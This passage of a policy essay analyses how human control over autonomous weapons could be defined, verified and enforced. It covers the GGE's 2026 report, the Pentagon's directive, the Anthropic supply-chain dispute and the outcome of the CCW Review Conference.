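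Better recognition could make proliferation more dangerous because it would help people who want to kill a particular person. One of SIPRI's hypothetical munitions used facial recognition to find high-ranking members of the enemy's forces, and a government could use the same software to find a journalist.

Poor target recognition is a good reason to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons now, but it can't justify a permanent ban if sensors may improve. Concerns about dignity and proliferation could justify a permanent ban, although saving enough lives can outweigh dignity. Proliferation is the better basis because many of the people it threatens live far from any war and would gain nothing from more accurate attacks on soldiers.

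## Turning human control into rules

Inspectors can check a ban on a weapon by looking for the weapon itself, such as mines in a depot. A rule on human control is harder to check, because two drones with the same camera, motor and warhead may differ only in a few lines of code that make one of them wait for a person to approve an attack. Governments choosing between forms of control therefore need to know whether they can define each form precisely, whether outsiders can tell if an army complies, and who can act if it doesn't.

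### The five forms as rules

| Form | What a precise rule could require | What outsiders can check | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person authorises each target before the weapon can fire | Whether the weapon has any link to an operator | Commanders, or a lock built into the weapon |
| Veto | A minimum delay before each strike and a maximum number of weapons per supervisor | Whether a stop command works in a demonstration | Commanders, through staffing and training |
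| Advance limits | A maximum area, duration and number of strikes, and a list of target types | Endurance, crash sites and what the weapon hit | Commanders, and courts that obtain the mission file |
| Design control | Specified tests and a legal review before use and after every major change | Whether a state has a review procedure, but rarely the results | Ministries that refuse to buy and governments that refuse to license exports |
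| After-action review | Records to keep, a deadline and independent investigators | Whether the state publishes its findings | Military and civilian courts |

A requirement for human approval is easy to state but hard to check. An army could show inspectors a drone that waits for an operator and load different software the next day. An approved strike also looks the same from the ground as an unapproved one. Physical evidence can sometimes show that approval was impossible. The drones that attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contacting an operator, so nobody could have approved a target that they found after launch. Antennas would have shown only that approval was possible.

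An army can require approval through orders or build the requirement into the weapon. The Iranian crew that shot down Flight 752 was supposed to get permission, but could fire without it. A lock that needs a code from a superior would have prevented the crew from firing without permission. But the government that installs such a lock can also order engineers to remove it, so a rule requiring locks restrains crews better than it restrains states.

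A human veto is similarly hard to verify. Inspectors can time the delay before a strike and test the stop command, but they can't know whether a supervisor in battle was watching four drones or twelve. Staffing plans and training records give some indication, if the army shares them.

Advance limits are easier to check because some of them have physical effects. Suppose a munition flies at 100 km/h and its battery lasts 60 minutes (the numbers are invented). If troops launch it 25 km from its search area, it arrives after 15 minutes and can search for up to 45. A rule that limits searches to 20 minutes depends on a software setting that may not be recoverable from the wreckage. If the rule instead limited the battery to 35 minutes, a munition launched from that distance could search for at most 20 minutes, and anyone who recovered one could test the battery design. The battery limit is less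 precise, because the same munition launched from 5 km away could still search for 32 minutes.

Strikes that breach limits on target types also leave evidence. If a state promises that its munitions attack only radars, but people keep finding fragments of them in buses, the state needs to explain those strikes. One could be an accident, but twenty suggest that the target profile is wrong or that the promise was false.

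Enforcing control over a weapon's design depends on documents that states and companies keep secret. A rule can require a legal review, but outsiders who see only a certificate can't tell whether testers tried the weapon on objects it might mistake for targets, such as muddy tractors. The best time to enforce the rule is before purchase, when a ministry can refuse to pay until it has seen the test results. Enforcement becomes harder once the army owns the weapon and engineers are updating its software every few weeks.

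### What investigators need after a strike

After-action review has to establish why a weapon struck what it did. For a loitering munition, investigators would want the mission file, which should show who activated it and what target profile, area and time limit they set. They would also need the software version, the planners' information about civilians, the sensor readings that matched the target profile, and any warnings people sent. With these records, investigators can distinguish between a false match, an outdated map and a commander who ignored a warning, since different people may be responsible for each.

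Many of these weapons destroy themselves when they strike. The sensor readings are then lost unless the weapon transmitted them, which jamming may have prevented. A tougher memory chip could survive, but the wreck usually lies on the enemy's side, and armies encrypt or erase data to keep it from them. The attacker may therefore have the mission file while the wreckage is with the victims. A rule can at least require the attacker to save the mission file before launch, when neither jamming nor the explosion can interfere.

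Armies also have a reason to alter embarrassing records. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes a partial remedy using cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. An army could keep its strike records secret but send each record's hash to an international body soon after the strike. If investigators later obtained the record, they could recompute the hash and see whether anyone had changed the file. The hash can't show that the record was true when the army made it. But if a strike is proven and the army filed no hash for it, the missing hash is itself a breach.

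Which strikes to review matters as much as how to record them. If armies investigate only after a complaint, they will miss strikes that killed every witness. Random checks would find some of these. The imaginary weapon makes 10 wrongful strikes in 1,000 attacks. Reviewers who examined 100 of those attacks at random would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten, and examining 300 would cut that chance to about 3%. This assumes that they can recognise a wrongful strike, which would often require interviews or photographs from the site.

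The investigators' purpose affects what people tell them. Operators who expect a prosecution have a reason to hide mistakes, and investigators looking for someone to blame may stop at the operator, as the Navy's first inquiry into the USS John S. McCain collision did. Civil aviation separates the inquiry into causes from any legal proceedings. Armies could do the same, though the causal inquiry's findings would have to reach the people who design and buy the weapon.

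In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum present a framework for "comprehensive human oversight" that can help find gaps in such arrangements. It has three layers: the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that govern them. It considers each layer before, during and after the weapon's use, which gives nine places where control can exist or be missing. They argue that states need to combine mechanisms from all three layers to keep these weapons controllable and their users accountable.

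The framework makes it harder to pass off one kind of oversight as complete control. For example, a state might have a good military court, which belongs to the institutional layer after use, but no technical records for the court to examine. However, filling all nine places doesn't prove that control is adequate, because either a poor test or a thorough one would fill the same place.

The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) reports that ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier, probably the first people such drones had killed. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the institute, argues that current international proposals leave an enforcement gap when a weapon operates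 without human control.

Somebody selected that area and launched the drones, so there is a person to question. The court would have to find out what that person knew about who else might be in the area, and without a saved mission file it would have little evidence beyond that person's own account.

### What the GGE agreed about control

Paragraph 36 of the report that the GGE on LAWS adopted in September 2026 sets out measures of control. They developed from a list in the group's draft of 18 December 2025, which covered the five forms of control very unevenly.

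| Form | December 2025 draft | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of identification, selection and engagement | Any requirement to authorise a particular target |
| Veto | People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself | A supervisor, since a self-destruct timer is enough |
| Advance limits | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, and no significant change to mission parameters without a human | Any figures |
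| Design control | Legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and measures against automation bias | Any duty to show others the results |
| After-action review | Effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may violate IHL | Outside investigators and a list of records to keep |

The draft covered advance limits in the most detail, which makes sense because they suit the widest range of weapons. An army could still claim to have complied whether it let a weapon search 50 km² for six hours or 10 km² for one hour. Under the draft, users would have to be able to anticipate and control the effects, which could rule out the wider search in some places, but each army would decide that for itself.

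The provision on mission parameters was more precise. It would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own limits, including through machine learning during the mission. Paragraph 36(d) of the adopted report covers this subject. Türkiye's reading, recorded in the United Nations transcript, is that the paragraph does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is harmless enough, but self-protection could be more serious if it allowed a drone to attack whoever fired at it, because no human would have considered that target.

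States also disagreed over whether the measures were obligations. In the 2026 debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC argued that all of them were necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. It pointed out that the text already set no maximum area or time. Canada replied that the measures should depend on context and were neither existing nor cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would turn essential safeguards into options.

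The ICRC has the better argument about limits on target types, area and time. A commander who has set no boundary can't predict what a weapon will hit, so some boundary is needed in every context. Canada's point is stronger for deactivation. A ship's crew may be unable to stop a particular shot, and a munition in a heavily jammed area may never receive a command to deactivate.

Türkiye's statement also indicates which provisions states worded most firmly. It named paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 as examples of provisions that use "must". It did not name paragraph 36, though it did not present the list as complete. Paragraph 37 covers legal reviews, which the December draft had placed under "should", so at least one provision on design control seems to have become firmer. Türkiye added that "must" reflects only the obligations a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol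 I, the treaty that requires such reviews, so on its own reading paragraph 37 may create no new obligation for it.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States had already agreed that both judgement and control were important, but in March 2026 they still couldn't agree on how to word them, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. The Chair later proposed "control and human judgement", and the adopted report uses that order.

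Grammatically, "human" now describes only the judgement. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over a weapon while it operates. It argued that people can exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain also welcomed the new word order, arguing that human mechanisms are only part of the controls an army needs. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old wording but would accept the new one. Portugal was concerned that control should be inherently human.

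The United States had objected to the old phrase in 2025 because it put judgement and control "in a single package", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The United States argued that a single standard would leave more room for different interpretations, and wanted the group to detail the existing legal requirements and specific measures for applying them. Austria answered that the phrase did not go far beyond existing law, which already connects control with predictability.

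The American objection is reasonable up to a point. An officer can't work out from the phrase "human judgement and control" how long a munition may search, but could from a list of specific limits. However, the objection supports more detailed measures, so it is hard to reconcile with the later American effort to weaken the text, which Human Rights Watch describes. Reversing the order of "judgement" and "control" also doesn't make the standard more precise.

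The change matters more for veto than for advance limits. A boundary that software enforces still counts as human control if a commander chose it carefully. But a state could now call the boundary "control" and the launch decision "human judgement", and claim to have satisfied the phrase even if nobody could stop the attack. Bangladesh similarly feared that wording allowing people to exercise control "directly or indirectly" could make human involvement remote or merely procedural.

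Some states had wanted to prevent this. One proposed edit required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the weapon operated. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy, and gave the example of air defences that have seconds to respond. That example justifies an exception for air defence, but not for a munition that searches a valley for hours after its users have lost the ability to call it off. Being able to stop a weapon is also much less demanding than controlling it constantly.

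The ICRC took a position between the two sides. It agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but argued that people must control the weapon's effects in each specific attack. This standard is more useful than either phrase because an army can try to show that it complied, for instance with a recent traffic count and a known false-match rate.

### What dropped out of the text

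Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were the first terms to be removed. Human Rights Watch lists them among the removals from the final version, but they were already missing from the December 2025 draft.

A requirement close to predictability survived. According to the United Nations transcript, when the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, he described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A commander who meets that requirement knows roughly what the weapon will do, but it is much less useful to investigators, who need to find out afterwards why the weapon did something else. Without traceability, what Verdiesen calls the technical layer is nearly empty after use, so a state can promise an investigation and still field a weapon that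 keeps no useful record.

The other removals came after the December draft, which called for the people assessing an attack to have "due regard for ethical considerations". The adopted report has no such reference. IHL can justify preventing unlawful harm and holding someone responsible, but the argument from dignity goes beyond IHL. Governments that want a person to consider each human target will find it harder to base that demand on the report.

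The December draft also required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in the design, development and use of these weapons. Human Rights Watch reports that the references to design and development have since been removed. Legal reviews still affect design, but mostly after engineers have made the important choices. If nobody requires a stop command or a data recorder at the start, a reviewer may have to choose between rejecting an expensive weapon and accepting it without that feature.

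*Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), by researchers at a Dutch think tank, finds that the GGE's framework places few direct obligations on the companies that build autonomous weapons. It calls for continuing legal review of systems that undergo material changes, stronger technical standards, and a way for industry and independent experts to inform future rules. Technical standards could restore some of what the diplomats removed, since a buyer can require a data recorder by contract even if no treaty mentions one.

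It is less clear how far states narrowed the law the text refers to. Human Rights Watch describes a change from all international law to IHL alone, while In den Bosch's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is wider than IHL. Both versions focus on war. Bangladesh had argued for a broader reference that included human rights law where it applies, and that law matters most if police start using these weapons.

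### Who decides how much control is enough

Russia would leave the forms and methods of control to each state. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could greatly help states comply with IHL. A state may well know its own weapons best, but under this approach one army could require approval of every human target while another treated a general order to launch as enough. Both would claim to keep humans in control, and outsiders would have no agreed standard for disputing either claim.

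Türkiye accepts more of the common text but wants to limit its consequences. It rejected constant direct control and stated that nothing in the report requires states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Armies have reason to protect these, because an enemy that knew how a weapon recognises targets could build better decoys. States could still agree to share less sensitive evidence, such as the test conditions and the number of civilian vehicles used in the tests.

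Austria warned the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. It complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted states to negotiate a protocol based on the agreed text. Its warning about differing interpretations is persuasive, since IHL specialists have split evenly over the same imaginary weapon. But a binding protocol would help only if it settled such disagreements. If it repeated paragraph 36 without adding figures or duties to keep records, states could interpret it as freely as they do now.

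China said little about control at that meeting. Its delegate welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules within the CCW and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. China had been more specific in a 2022 working paper, which proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Their characteristics included lethality, a complete lack of human control during the task, no way to stop them, indiscriminate killing and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all of these characteristics to be banned, the ban would cover almost no weapons, because adding an off switch would be enough to avoid it.

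### The Pentagon's directive and a supplier's conditions

The United States already has a national rule, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". Engineers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding. Certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need.

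The directive is strongest on design control. Its two reviews take place while officials can still refuse funding or permission, and it specifies which officials must decide. It is much vaguer about control during an attack, because "appropriate" can mean approval for one weapon and a decision to launch for another. The Pentagon sees this flexibility as a strength, which it is for missile defence.

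Outsiders can read the directive but can't normally see the reviews. Congress has required the Pentagon to report on changes to the directive and on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, which gives legislators some oversight. But they still depend on what the Pentagon tells them, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive it has to follow.

Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September.

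The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In mid-November, the appeals ruling still stood and Anthropic was asking the full court to rehear the case.

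The dispute shows how little a supplier can do alone to limit the use of its product. To enforce a condition on use, a company must be able to see what the customer does with the product or withhold it, and here the government treated that kind of influence as a danger. A customer that dislikes the condition can also buy from a competitor. Suppliers can still build useful features, such as records and stop commands, but only a legislature or the buyer itself could impose a rule on every supplier.

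### What the Review Conference decided

In the autumn of 2026, binding rules had broad support among countries. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW to start negotiating an instrument. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But the resolution could not bind the CCW, where any member can block a decision.

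Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a legally binding protocol. According to Løvold, a group of seven had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

The conference ended on 21 November without committing to a protocol. It gave the GGE a mandate to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms and had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons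 rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Russia raised procedural objections.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which had counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, criticised it as a diluted mandate that delays a ban on anti-personnel weapons. Both descriptions are reasonable. The GGE now has a task to complete rather than another open-ended discussion to hold, but a state that opposes binding rules can help draft the text for two years and then refuse to make it binding.

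Limits on search time and requirements for human approval need a binding rule more than testing and record-keeping do. An army can adopt voluntary guidelines on testing and record-keeping because it benefits from weapons that work and from learning why they failed. It has less reason to keep a voluntary limit on search time when a longer search would find more targets, or to wait for approval when it suspects that the enemy doesn't. These two controls also need evidence that other armies are keeping to them, but the CCW has no inspectors to collect it.

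States that want binding rules could also negotiate a separate treaty without the opponents, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines. It could set stricter limits and require better records, but the United States and Russia would probably stay out, leaving two of the main military powers bound only by existing law and their own policies.
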